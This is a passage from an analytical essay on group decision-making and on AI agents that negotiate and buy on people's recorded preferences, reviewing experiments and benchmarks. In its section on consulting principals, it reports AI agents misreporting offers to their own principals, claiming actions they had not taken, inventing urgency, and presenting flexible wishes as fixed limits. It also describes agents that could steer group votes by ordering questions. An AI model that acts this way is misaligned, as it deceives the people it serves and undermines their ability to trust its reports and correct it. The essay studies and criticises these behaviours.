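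This objection is serious, but rules can still help. People have to think further ahead to fight over a rule than over tonight's noise, and they may not know whether the rule will help or hurt them next year. Paul may accept a rule that costs him $40 this time if he expects it to help him later. Rules probably work best when people adopt them before they know which disputes will arise, and work badly when someone writes them during a dispute.

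### Power over the agenda

A rule about order also gives power to whoever applies it. As Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) point out, the person who controls the agenda still needs a majority to pass anything. But this safeguard can be very weak in a cycle like the building's, where a majority prefers each option to at least one other.

The chair can get any of the three policies from the same residents, without doing anything that looks unfair, by choosing which general question they vote on first. Suppose each resident supports the answer that keeps their favourite option available. If the chair asks "Do we want a rule at all?", Paul and Nora say yes, and X then beats Y in the second vote. If the chair asks "Should everyone have to pay for something?", Paul and Leo say no, and Z then beats X. If the chair asks "Should we ban evening music?", Nora and Leo say no, and Y then beats Z.

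Levine and Plott (1975) tested this on a real flying club that was choosing a fleet of aircraft. They helped design the agenda to produce a particular fleet, and the members chose it. Because a single result could have been luck, they also ran several series of experiments. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, conclude from these that nobody can dismiss the club's decision as accidental. In the process they studied, people vote between sets of options, as in the chair's three questions. Their theory treats each voter as following one of several decision rules with some probability, so a chair could steer a group without knowing exactly how any one member thinks.

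*No Way Out* (2025) notes that legislatures, academic committees, boardrooms and international negotiations commonly take a series of votes, each between two alternatives. An AI agent that gathers a group's preferences could easily end up in the chair's position. Even if it chose the order of its questions for convenience, that order might decide the result. The residents would be unlikely to notice, because each would see only their own questions.

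The ways to limit this power have drawbacks. Drawing the voting order by lot prevents anyone from steering the vote, but it leaves the policy to chance whenever there is a cycle. Publishing the order in advance lets people object to it, but it also gives someone like Leo time to work out how to vote dishonestly. An agent could instead ask for full rankings, check every pair and announce any cycle before anyone chooses a tie-breaking rule. That seems the fairest of these methods, though it requires people to rank every option, including ones they have barely thought about.

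### How often cycles happen

Cycles seem to be uncommon in elections. If three people rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or about 6 per cent. In a 2014 review of studies covering 265 elections, Adrian Van Deemen found 25 cycles, or about 9 per cent. That figure may be too high, because researchers have more reason to write about elections with cycles. But many elections record only each voter's favourite, so some cycles go unnoticed.

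The numbers are low partly because people often disagree along a single line, such as left to right or strict to lenient. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces no cycle if everyone's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite point on the same line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that the rankings in Condorcet's paradox don't fit any such line. In the building, X, Y and Z could run from strictest to most lenient, with soundproofing as the compromise in the middle. Paul and Nora fit this pattern. Leo originally didn't, because he preferred both ends to the middle. When the grant led him to rank soundproofing second, his preferences fitted too, and the cycle disappeared.

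Discussion can have the same effect without changing anyone's favourite. In a 2013 study, Christian List, Robert Luskin and colleagues compared people's rankings before and after organised discussions of public issues. The rankings were generally closer to single-peaked afterwards, especially on issues that had received little public attention. Participants could still disagree on the answer as long as they agreed on what the disagreement was about. Such discussions take a lot of time, and whoever leads them can influence which line people adopt. If the building's chair describes the dispute as a choice between strict and lenient rules, Y becomes the natural compromise, but if the chair describes it as a question of how much money to spend, Y becomes an extreme option.

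The election results and the evidence on discussion offer little reassurance about dividing money. Whatever split of the $90 the residents choose, at least one of them receives something, and the other two can vote to take it and share it. Discussion cannot arrange the possible splits along a line that removes this incentive. A residents' meeting choosing among three policies may seldom need a rule about the order of votes, but agents dividing a fixed sum by majority vote will always need a rule that ends the bargaining.

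## A group whose plans change though its members do not

The cycles in the residents' votes and the factories' deals required at least three parties. When a choice is about timing, two people can reverse their joint plans even if each knows exactly what they want and never changes their mind.

Economists describe patience with a discount factor, the fraction of its value that something keeps when it moves one period further into the future. If Iris has a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a treat worth 10 to her on the day is worth 9 when it is a year away and 8.1 when it is two years away. In general:

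value today = δᵗ × value on the day

Here δ is the discount factor and t is the number of years to wait. Someone who discounts like this never reverses a choice just because time has passed. If Iris can have a treat worth 10 in year five or one worth 14 in year six, she prefers the 14 whenever anyone asks her, because each extra year of waiting reduces a treat's value to her by a tenth. Her preferences are time-consistent, meaning that a plan she judges best when she makes it still seems best to her when she has to carry it out.

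People differ a great deal in patience. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) cites a survey of about 7,000 students in 53 countries. Australia had the lowest discount rate, 14 per cent a year, or a discount factor of about 0.88. The median country's rate was 100 per cent, or a factor of 0.5.

### Two housemates and one holiday

Iris shares a holiday fund with Sam, whose discount factor is 0.5, and they always travel together. In year five the fund can pay for a holiday worth 10 to each of them, or they can wait until year six for one worth 14 to each. Their agent gives them equal weight and picks whichever holiday has the higher average value. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the year-five holiday and the second is for the year-six one.

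| When the agent asks | Iris | Sam | Average | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years ahead | 5.90 or 7.44 | 0.31 or 0.22 | 3.11 or 3.83 | Wait |
| One year ahead | 9.00 or 11.34 | 5.00 or 3.50 | 7.00 or 7.42 | Wait |
| In year five | 10.00 or 12.60 | 10.00 or 7.00 | 10.00 or 9.80 | Go now |

In every row, Iris wants to wait and Sam does not. But from five years away, Sam hardly cares about either holiday, so his objection counts for only 0.09 against Iris's gain of 1.54. In year five, his objection counts for 3 and her gain for 2.6, so the agent cancels the plan to wait.

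Economists call this pattern present bias, because the sooner option gains appeal as it gets close. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show that it appears whenever a group adds up the values of members who differ in patience but otherwise have the same tastes. They also show that a large group whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 values something t periods away at 1/(1 + t) of its full value, a standard formula for describing impulsive individuals. An agent that knew Iris and Sam only through their joint account might therefore conclude that they lacked self-control and try to protect them from a temptation neither feels.

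### Why a cleverer rule does not help

The two economists published a more general result in *Collective dynamic choice* (2015). It applies to people who differ in patience but share one stream of consumption, as Iris and Sam share their holidays. If a rule for combining their preferences follows every unanimous preference, as Arrow also required, it is dictatorial or time-inconsistent. A rule is dictatorial if it gives the group the preferences of one member, or of several equally patient members.

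Arrow's theorem allows for any individual rankings, whereas this one applies even to a household of two people with very orderly preferences. "Dictatorial" also has a milder meaning here. Pakhnin points out that a rule that always follows the member with the middle discount factor counts as dictatorial, even though that member has no special power and a different person may fill the role in another group.

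The proof starts from a 1960 result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a consistent group must discount as a single person does, with one fixed discount factor. Suppose the agent chooses 0.7, halfway between Sam and Iris. Someone then offers to change the household's budget by adding $49 this year, taking away $140 next year and adding $100 the year after. If a dollar buys the same enjoyment in every year, the change is worth this much today to a person with discount factor δ:

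49 − 140δ + 100δ² = 100(δ − 0.7)²

A square is never negative, and this one is zero only when δ is 0.7. So Iris and Sam each gain $4, while the agent calculates a gain of zero. If the first payment drops from $49 to $47, Iris and Sam still gain $2 each, but the agent now calculates a loss of $2 and turns down an offer they both want.

Similar offers create the same problem for any other discount factor that belongs to neither of them. The agent can avoid it only by using Iris's factor or Sam's, which means following just one of them. Jackson and Yariv's full proof also covers people who value extra spending less when they already have plenty, and shows that the group must copy one member's tastes as well as that member's patience.

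The construction needs at least three periods. For a single treat, such as the holiday, a factor of 0.7 overrides no unanimous wish, and the agent would choose the year-five holiday whenever anyone asked. An agent that handles only one-off choices could reasonably use that factor. But it can override a unanimous wish when a choice spreads costs and benefits over several years, as savings, loans and repairs do.

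In a vote, a member whose patience lies between the others' can still lose. Suppose a third housemate, Kit, has a discount factor of 0.7, between Iris's and Sam's. Iris and Sam both want the $47 offer, so they outvote Kit. Pakhnin shows that the middle member's ideal plan can lose in the same way, because the patient and impatient members vote together to move spending from the middle years to the early and late years. Every other plan can also lose to some alternative. The middle member's plan does win if people may vote only on one another's ideal plans, but that rule excludes every compromise.

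### People choosing for a group

Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested whether people who choose for others behave as the theory predicts in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*. Sixty participants at a laboratory in Los Angeles made 38 choices, each of which set the payments for a group of three. To control how patient the group's members were, the experimenters replaced real delays with coloured tokens, blue for the first period, red for the second and grey for the third. A member with a discount factor of 0.9 received 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. Participants mostly saw the amounts after this conversion, and a separate test with the tokens themselves produced much the same choices.

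In one pair of questions, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received 80 cents either way. Participants first chose between 105 blue tokens, worth 105 cents to each of the two members, and 160 red tokens, which came later and were worth 32 cents to one and 144 cents to the other. They also chose between the same tokens with both options delayed by one period, which made the blue tokens worth 21 and 95 cents and the red tokens 6 and 130 cents. More than a third took the sooner, blue tokens in the first question and the later, red ones in the second. Anyone who simply adds up the two members' payments will do this, because the blue tokens have the higher total in the first question (210 cents against 176) and the red tokens have the higher total in the second (136 cents against 116).

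Across all such questions, three quarters of the participants showed present bias, and only one of the 60 was consistent. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total. The rest also disliked inequality to some degree.

This is good evidence about how people combine other people's interests, but weaker evidence that they would abandon a plan. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that nobody in the experiment revisited an earlier decision. A proper test would let people choose a plan, then ask them after the first instalment had been paid whether they wanted to continue.

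In *Fickle groups*, Chaudhry and Hussain (2024) used real delays, asking 425 female community health workers in Pakistan to divide a set of household visits between two days a week apart, first a week in advance and again on the morning of the first day. Deciding alone, the workers gave the first day about 9 per cent fewer visits when it had arrived than when it was a week away. Deciding in random pairs, they gave it 13 per cent fewer. Because individuals also showed the bias, the theorem can't account for all of it. The more present-biased partner had most of the influence. Differences in patience within the pair also helped explain the result, as the theory predicts.

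An experiment at the University of Rennes seems to contradict all this. Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013), in *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, put 60 people into groups of five and brought them back twice, at four-week intervals. Each group had to decide what sum of money sooner was worth as much to it as €500 later, with either sum shared equally among its members. Members saw one another's answers in four straw polls and then voted, and the middle vote became the group's answer. The groups' choices were highly consistent over time, but the choices the researchers calculated for a planner combining the members' private answers were not, partly because the members' own answers had shifted.

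The groups managed this by becoming very patient. Most refused anything less than the full €500, however soon they could have it, although most members were impatient when they decided alone. Of the patient members, 78 per cent got the decision they privately wanted in more than four cases out of six, and none of the impatient members did. This result fits the theorem quite well, because the groups were consistent by following their most patient members.

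### Counting from a fixed date

Millner and Heal think a group can be consistent without ignoring anyone, and that the theorem rules this out only because of how it defines consistency. They separate three properties:

- *Stationarity*: delaying both options by the same time doesn't change which one the group prefers today.
- *Time invariance*: the group judges the future in the same way whatever the calendar date.
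- *Time consistency*: the group still prefers its earlier plan when the time comes to carry it out.

Any two of these properties imply the third. Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency combines stationarity with time invariance. A group whose members differ in patience can't have stationarity if it gives weight to the preferences of more than one member, but it can still keep to its plans if it gives up time invariance.

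To do this, the agent chooses a starting date and each member's weight on that date. It never sets the weights afresh. It multiplies each member's weight by their discount factor every year and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

weight in year t = (starting weight × δᵗ) ÷ (the sum of the same product for all members)

The next table does this for Iris and Sam, who start with equal weights. The last column shows how much the group values a holiday worth 14 next year, compared with 10 for going now.

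| Year | Iris's weight | Sam's weight | Value of waiting for the 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 9.8 |
| 1 | 64% | 36% | 10.6 |
| 2 | 76% | 24% | 11.3 |
| 5 | 95% | 5% | 12.3 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 12.6 |

In year five the group values waiting at 12.3 and going now at 10, so it keeps to its plan. The weights are carried forward from year zero, when Sam counted year five at only 3 per cent of its full value. But the group no longer treats the same offer the same way every year, since it would take the 10 in year zero and wait for the 14 in any later year.

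This is a freezing rule. It freezes the date from which the agent weighs Iris's and Sam's wishes against each other, not the wishes themselves, which never changed.

Millner and Heal defend it with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who ignores the past sees two women with equal claims and unequal savings, and gives some of Bertha's money to Ada. Most people would find this unfair to Bertha. A planner who counts from the date of the inheritance leaves Bertha's money alone.

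Millner and Heal cite a study of real households by Adams and colleagues, which strongly rejected the idea that households discount with a single shared factor. The study found considerable support for a model in which the members' weights shift over time as the formula requires.

### Who pays for the frozen date

The defence works less well for Sam than for the twins. Ada loses her claim because she has already spent her share, but Sam hasn't had an extra holiday. If the couple had made many joint decisions since year zero, his equal say in the early years would have compensated him for losing influence now. If this holiday is the only decision, he gives up his influence and gets nothing in return.

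In year zero, Sam values the loss from waiting at only 0.09, so he would gladly have agreed to wait in return for a treat worth 0.1 that day. In year five, he values the same loss at 3. An agent that freezes the weights should therefore compensate the impatient member when it does so, while the loss to each side is still small.

The rule also depends on figures that nobody knows exactly. Sam's discount factor comes from his own answers, and people's answers to the same question vary from day to day. The formula compounds any error each year. If his true factor is 0.7 rather than 0.5, he should have 22 per cent of the weight in year five, more than four times what the agent gives him.

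Then somebody has to choose the starting date. For the twins, the day of the inheritance is an obvious choice. Iris and Sam could count from the day they moved in, the day they opened the holiday fund or the day they installed the agent. They wait for the better holiday if the count starts in year zero and go at once if it starts in year five, so Iris has a reason to argue for the earliest date and Sam for the latest. The agent's supplier could also set the date by accident, with an update that resets everyone's weights.

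Newcomers are even harder to accommodate. Suppose Lena, who is as impatient as Sam, moves in during year five. If the agent treats her as if she had been there from the start, she gets only about 5 per cent of the weight, because of years in which she had no say. If it gives all three people equal weight, the value of waiting falls to 8.9 and the agent cancels the plan because she moved in.

Millner and Heal discuss a larger version of this problem, in which a country finds enough oil to last for generations. The country could stay consistent by fixing in advance how much weight to give citizens who are not yet born. But the people alive at any time would then have to set aside their own opinions about how much the future matters, and Millner and Heal expect them to make a new decision instead. They think weights fixed at the start best describe a group with stable membership, while weights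 chosen anew best describe a group whose membership changes.

Pakhnin describes another approach, by Feng and Ke, that may suit a changing group better. The group considers future members' wishes from the outset and must follow a wish only if all members at every date share it. If members differ only in patience, the group can use one constant discount factor, provided it is higher than that of the least patient member. A factor of 0.7 would become acceptable for a household like Iris and Sam's. The agent could reject the $47 offer because next year's members would have to give up $140 and get only $100 back a year later. The drawback is that today's members can all want something and still not get it. That is easier to justify if the people who would receive the $47 will have moved out before the $140 is due.

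### When the agent asks everyone again

An agent for a household or a residents' association will probably ask the members regularly what they want and give everyone an equal say each time. This procedure made Iris and Sam cancel their holiday, though it seems careful and fair. The agent had their preferences right every time, so more accurate answers would not have helped.

The reversals can be expensive. Suppose the fund starts with a booking for year five. In year zero the agent pays a small fee to move it to year six, and in year five it pays another to move it back. Iris and Sam have then paid two fees to keep their original booking. A trader could drain money from them this way, just as from someone with inconsistent prices, even though neither Iris nor Sam has inconsistent preferences. A neighbour who signs a long agreement with such a household also takes a risk, since its agent may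 try to cancel when the costly part arrives. Pakhnin gives the example of a planner who begins an expensive project one year and abandons it halfway through the next.

The agent can reduce the problem by distinguishing changes in Iris and Sam's preferences or circumstances from the effects of weighing their answers again. If Sam becomes more patient or loses his job, the plan should probably change. If every answer is the same as last year's, only the agent's decision to weigh them again can produce a new result. The agent should explain this to Iris and Sam before it cancels anything, because each may assume that the other has changed their mind.

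For a couple who expect to stay together, carrying the old weights forward seems reasonable if the impatient one gets something in return at the start. They could also avoid the question by splitting what they can. If Iris and Sam each had half the fund and were willing to travel separately, he could go in year five and she in year six. Pakhnin makes the same point about a village, which can divide a pasture into private plots but not a fishing ground, because the fish move.

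An association that replaces a shared roof has nothing to divide among its members, who come and go. Fresh weights are fairer than the founders' weights to someone who has just bought a flat, so the association may do better to use them and protect particular decisions, for example by signing a contract with the builder that is costly to break. Jackson and Yariv likewise conclude that groups giving weight to more than one member need such commitments to avoid reversals. The contract commits the members only to the roof work, but they will have to pay to break it even if they later find a good reason to stop.

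## AI agents that act on recorded preferences

An agent that asks everyone again each year can overturn a plan even if nobody likes it any less. Asking only once avoids this and takes less of people's time, but the agent then depends entirely on its first record of their preferences. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market whose agents asked people only once. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had AI agents buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees in its San Francisco office.

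### One interview, four markets

Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's standing instructions. Each person had $100 to spend. A program then gave the agents turns in a random order on Slack, the company's messaging system, where they posted items, haggled in ordinary English and closed deals. Nobody could step in or approve anything, so the interview froze each person's stated preferences until the market closed.

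More than 500 items were listed, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then brought in the goods and swapped them. At the same time, Anthropic ran three copies of the market with the same people and instructions. In the real market and one of the copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two copies, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

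The copies show how much a deal depends on the agent when the instructions stay the same. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. A lab-grown ruby fetched $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two markets, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. Both bike prices presumably satisfied the seller's instructions. A minimum price rules out low offers but doesn't specify how long the agent should hold out for more.

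Anthropic found no clear effect from telling an agent how to haggle once it accounted for sellers' asking prices. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher.

Before learning which market was real, the participants ranked their results from all four. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen of them ranked the Opus result higher and 11 ranked the Haiku result higher, a split that could easily be chance. People also rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Anthropic concludes that those with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. That may be right, but the four results also contained different items, and someone could sensibly prefer getting a book they wanted to saving $5. We can't tell these explanations apart from the rankings of 28 people.

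One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste accurately but apparently had no information that he owned the board. Wanting a snowboard usually depends on not having one, so this was a contingent preference recorded without its condition. One more question in the interview or a message before the purchase would have caught the mistake.

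The experiment can't show whether anyone's wants changed, because nobody repeated the interview. If the bike's owner was unhappy with $38, he might have grown fonder of the bike, explained himself badly in the interview or had a weak negotiator, and a question about satisfaction can't show which. It is encouraging that 46 per cent of those asked said they would pay for such a service, but they were volunteers spending the company's money, mostly on things their colleagues wanted to get rid of. The time between interview and exchange was also short compared with the months that an agreement between Nora and Paul would have to last.

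Anthropic says in a footnote that it doesn't think real agents should work without any human involvement. Asking both parties to approve each of the 186 deals would have required 372 approvals, or between five and six per person on average. At a minute each, that would have taken less time than the interview did. It is harder to say how much the approvals would have helped.

### Consulting the person during the talks

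In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the principal stays involved. They ran 11,200 negotiations using eight AI models and seven games, such as agreeing on the price of a used bicycle, splitting $100, or dividing food, water and firewood between two campers. In half the negotiations, the agents had their principals' preferences in their instructions and bargained alone. In the other half, another AI model played the principal on one side. That side's agent could interview its principal beforehand and consult them during the talks, and it needed their consent to close a deal. The agent on the other side still worked alone.

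Sides with a principal earned 13.7 per cent more on average. In another version, the principal took part in the opening interview and then left everything to the agent, and the gain was 7.0 per cent. When the principal gave only replies like "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared (−0.3 per cent).

Consulting a principal mostly changed how hard the agents bargained. Their higher earnings did not come from knowing more about what the principal wanted, since an agent working alone had the complete preferences from the start, whereas one with a principal had to ask. In some games the agents that consulted opened with more demanding offers, and they generally conceded in smaller steps, making 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9. The largest gains came in a simple sale (36 per cent) and in splitting $100 (26 per cent), where every extra dollar for one side comes from the other. There was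 no clear gain in the two games where both sides could benefit by trading items they valued differently. Consultation seems to have made the agents tougher but no better at finding deals that benefit both sides, so much of the advantage might cancel out if both sides did it.

The agents also became less accurate about what their principals wanted. Pan and colleagues use the term "preference hardening" for telling the other side that a flexible wish is a fixed limit. Agents did this in 2.92 per cent of runs when working alone and in 17.35 per cent with a principal present. In one run, the principal said that a figure was a target and shouldn't be treated as a limit, but the agent then told the other side it was "non-negotiable". Hardening was almost unrelated to how much the agents earned.

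An agent that reports a preferred price as a minimum could easily lose its user a deal. Suppose Paul holds the right to quiet and tells his agent that he would like $15 to let Nora play piano for an evening, but would take less tonight. If his agent tells Nora's agent that $15 is his minimum, her agent will give up because she will pay at most $10, even though Paul would have taken $9. The error may also prevent later deals if Nora's agent stores $15 as Paul's minimum and never makes another offer.

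In the experiment, a formula fixed each principal's preferences, so the agents must have introduced the change. Real people sometimes give different answers to the same question, as the kidney experiments showed, so an outsider who read only the agents' messages could not tell whether a person had wavered or an agent had hardened a wish. Pan and colleagues don't count hardening as misconduct, because human negotiators use it as a legitimate tactic. That view is reasonable for selling a used car, but it is hard to defend when the principal has told the agent not to harden their wishes.

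Agents also misled their own principals. In 14.3 per cent of runs with a principal, the agent misreported the talks, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or invented a reason to hurry. For example, an agent might report an offer of $52 when the real one was $48. The rate ranged from 50 per cent of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.6 per cent with GPT-5.6 Terra, so choosing a different model could remove most of the problem.

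This weakens the case for asking again, because a new answer depends on the facts the person is given. If Paul accepts $7 because his agent wrongly tells him that Nora has refused to go higher, his consent is very weak evidence of his price. In a further test with four of the models, Pan and colleagues removed the final consent step. Misconduct towards the principal fell from 13.4 to 4.3 per cent of runs, while the extra earnings hardly changed. This doesn't make consent a bad idea, because removing the step gives the agent fewer chances to misreport but also takes away the principal's chance to refuse.

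Letting the principal read the agents' messages to each other did not reduce the misreporting, though a careful reader could at least catch it. It would probably be safer if ordinary software copied the other side's offer directly onto Paul's screen, so that his agent could comment on the offer but not restate it.

The simulated principals never changed their minds, so the study measures the effect of consultation when there is nothing new to learn. It leaves out what may be the best reason to ask Paul, which is that he might no longer want what he wanted in January.

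### Noticing that someone has changed

An agent could also keep its record current without asking, by inferring preferences from what its principal says and does. Several research groups published benchmarks for this ability in 2026. They write a simulated person's preferences in advance, change some of them partway through, and check whether the agent tracks the changes.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, study preferences about how a person wants to be helped, such as how much the agent should explain and when it may act without checking. Permission to act without checking matters a good deal in bargaining, because it determines how far an agent may commit its principal. Li and colleagues based four simulated people on characters from the television comedies *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, changing the names so that the models couldn't rely on knowledge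 of the shows. Each person had 14 kinds of preference, with separate settings for work and private life, and dealt with the agent in 99 sessions over four simulated months. In five of these sessions, the consequences of something the agent did led the person to revise a setting. For instance, someone might start insisting on approving messages after one went out too early.

At the end, the agents had to choose the right setting without being told what it was. Random choice would have been right 45 per cent of the time, and agents with no memory were right 50 per cent of the time. Three memory systems that search past conversations for material similar to the current request did no better than no memory. A simpler system, which keeps a file of notes and rereads the whole file every time, reached 59 per cent. Agents that received the correct setting in their instructions nearly always chose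 it, so the difficulty was having the right information when they needed it.

For preferences that had changed, Li and colleagues gave credit only if the agent was right both before and after the change. Agents with the notes file met this standard in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for agents with no memory.

The searching systems had often stored the preference but failed to find it. One simulated person objected when the agent sent an unprompted reminder. Later, when the agent had to decide whether to send another, one search returned the reminder but not the objection. In a sample of 334 cases, the searches found a usable preference only 7 times. Paul's agent could make the same mistake. A search for "piano, evening, price" would find last month's deals with Nora, but it might miss a remark about his new shifts he made while asking about train times.

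The notes file more often led agents to apply a preference in the wrong context. In a private matter, one person asked the agent to deal with one task at a time. The agent recorded this as a general rule and followed it at work, where the person wanted several topics organised together. Where someone's work and private preferences differed, agents with the notes file got both right only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for agents with no memory. There were only 18 such pairs, so memory may not have made things worse, but it clearly didn't help.

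*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a buying agent does. Its agents order deliveries, use local shops and services, and book travel for 56 simulated people, who have more than 2,000 preferences between them. A preference can appear, lapse or change between tasks. Nobody tells the agent about these changes, so it has to infer them from conversations and from records of searches, orders and reviews, many of which are irrelevant.

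The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 50 per cent of attempts when it could read the person's whole history. It succeeded in all four attempts on only 34 per cent of tasks. Its average fell to 45 per cent when it used its own notes instead of the full history, and to 43 per cent when it used a search system. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now. The types of error are more informative than the scores. Agents often picked a popular or highly rated product when the person's past behaviour suggested a different choice, and their results generally got worse as the history grew longer.

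When Chen and colleagues supplied the correct preferences, the Claude models still averaged only 51 per cent. An agent that knows exactly what someone wants must still find the right product, weigh one wish against another and place the order properly. Some tasks also depended on a fact missing from the record, which the agent had to look up or ask about. The Claude models averaged 27 per cent on these tasks, against 46 per cent on the others, because agents tended to go ahead without the fact. Contingent preferences cause the same problem. An agent may correctly record that Paul tolerates noise only when he isn't working the next morning, and still sell an evening without checking his roster.

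### The work of correcting an agent

People don't have to fill in a form when an agent infers their preferences, but its mistakes burden them, partly because they have to explain themselves again. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effort by letting a simulated person correct the agent until it met all of their preferences, for up to ten turns.

One study tested memory systems on ten simulated people, whose preferences emerged in one conversation and became more detailed in later ones. The best system satisfied the person with its first reply on 55 per cent of requests about a single area of life, such as films. For requests that drew on several areas, the best score was 33 per cent, and the person typically had to write almost twice as much to get a satisfactory answer.

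The memory systems also received the same requests twice, first right after the relevant conversations and again at the end, after many unrelated ones. Every system chose the right answer less often the second time. An agent may therefore lose track of someone's wishes even if those wishes haven't changed. If Paul states his price in January and then asks about holidays and boiler repairs for three months, an error by the agent in April doesn't necessarily mean that he has become less sure about the piano.

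These tests reveal little about unstable preferences because each simulated change has a definite moment and a correct answer. Even in *PERMA*, where some people contradict themselves in the middle of a conversation, the researchers know what each person really prefers. The best memory system scored 81 per cent on multiple-choice questions without the contradictions and 85 per cent with them. Liu and colleagues suggest that a correction draws attention to the preference. That makes sense for someone who says a conference is too crowded and asks for a smaller one. But it doesn't help an agent decide what to do about Paul, who may say $12, $14 and $11 on three mornings for no reason. An agent that treats every new answer as an update would score well on real changes, but it would also mistake random variation like Paul's for a change in preference.

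*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,500 long, real conversations between people and chatbots, and human annotators checked what an assistant should remember from each. The best model scored 0.78 at updating a person's record after a new conversation, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and mistaken entries. Two human annotators agreed at 0.84 on a similar measure, so the model was not very far behind people. However, GPT-5.2 wrote the new conversations, so here too the changes of mind were artificial.

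Xiao and colleagues also found that memory systems can confuse role-play with fact, an error that scripted shoppers would be unlikely to reveal. People sometimes play characters when they talk to chatbots, and an assistant should not later treat a character's details as the person's own. All seven memory systems were worse at separating fact from fiction than the same model without a memory system. If Paul once asked a chatbot to help him write a story about a man who would pay anything for silence, he would not want an assistant to use that detail in his negotiations with Nora.

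### Labelling what has lapsed

Most memory systems either overwrite an old preference or keep it beside the new one with nothing to show which is current. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, propose a record with four parts:

- the *claim*, such as a price or a favourite brand;
- the *evidence*, meaning the messages or orders that support it;
- the *scope*, or the situations in which it applies;
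- the *status*, which is active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted because the person asked the assistant to stop using it.

A separately trained model writes the preference records. Paul's might contain "$15 for an evening of piano", with notes that two messages in January support it, that it applies before early shifts, and that it was superseded in June. Whenever a request comes in, the model rereads as much of the history as fits and passes only the relevant records to the agent that acts. In one test, a woman asked for dog food without naming a brand. The records listed the brand, the size, the address and two flavours. The first flavour was out of stock, and the agent ordered the second on all four attempts.

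On the *VitaBench 2.0* tasks, agents built on two models averaged 33 and 36 per cent with these records, compared with 31 and 32 per cent for the best rival memory system. The labels account for only part of this modest improvement. Lu and colleagues trained another version on the same examples without the evidence, scope and status labels, and it came within three points of the full version with both agents. On a separate question-answering test, most of the benefit came from training the writer to select what mattered for the request.

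The labels are more useful for seeing where an agent goes wrong. Lu and colleagues wrote ten short cases for each kind of change. When a newer preference had replaced an old one, both agents answered nine of the ten cases correctly. When the person had withdrawn a preference, one agent answered one case correctly and the other answered two, even though the record marked every withdrawal. Perhaps withdrawals are harder because the agent has no new preference to act on and falls back on the old one.

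Ten invented cases are weak evidence, but someone who has changed their mind would object most to an agent acting on the preference they retracted. Better note-taking won't fix this error, since the notes were right. A separate program that blocks any offer or purchase relying on a retracted entry, whatever the agent decides, may be a more reliable safeguard.

How well scope labels worked also depended on the agent reading them. In another ten cases, a preference applied only when the person was with a partner, and the question was about doing something alone. Given the same kind of record, one agent got all ten right and the other got only two.

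### Recording once, asking again or inferring

Each way of keeping a record current places its costs somewhere different.

| Method | Attention it takes | Typical errors | Tracing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record once | A few minutes at the start | The agent acts on old wishes or lacks a fact nobody asked about | Easy to compare the deal with the instructions, but they don't cover poor bargaining |
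| Ask again | Grows with the number of decisions | The person's answer varies, or the agent misdescribes the offer | The person approved the deal, possibly on false information |
| Infer continuously | Little at first, then corrections | The agent misses a change or applies a wish in the wrong context | Hard, unless each entry cites its evidence |

An agent can use a rough calculation to decide when to ask a question. Suppose it infers Paul's wishes and is wrong 40 per cent of the time, which is about how often the notes file failed. If a wrong decision costs him $5, he loses $2 per decision on average. If the agent asks him instead, he gives his usual answer 80 per cent of the time, so the average loss falls to $1. Asking is worthwhile if the interruption bothers him less than losing a dollar would. When a mistake costs 50 cents, asking saves him only 10 cents, and most people would rather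 be left alone. When a mistake costs $500, as it might in a year's agreement with Nora, asking saves him $100.

On these figures, an agent should infer Paul's wishes for small matters that come up every evening and ask him before anything large or lasting. But the agent has to recognise which case it is in, and the results on missing information suggest that agents often don't realise they need to ask, so I would not leave the decision entirely to them. Paul could set a few simple limits himself, such as requiring the agent to check with him before it spends more than $20, commits him for more than a month, or buys something he may already own. These limits will sometimes interrupt him unnecessarily, but that seems acceptable.

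Nora would rank the three methods differently. A price that Paul records once suits her best, because she can plan around it. If his agent asks him before every deal, she has to wait, and he may say no. Continuous inference is worst for her, because his price could jump after a remark she never heard. She can't check whether he changed his mind or his agent raised the price just to get more money.

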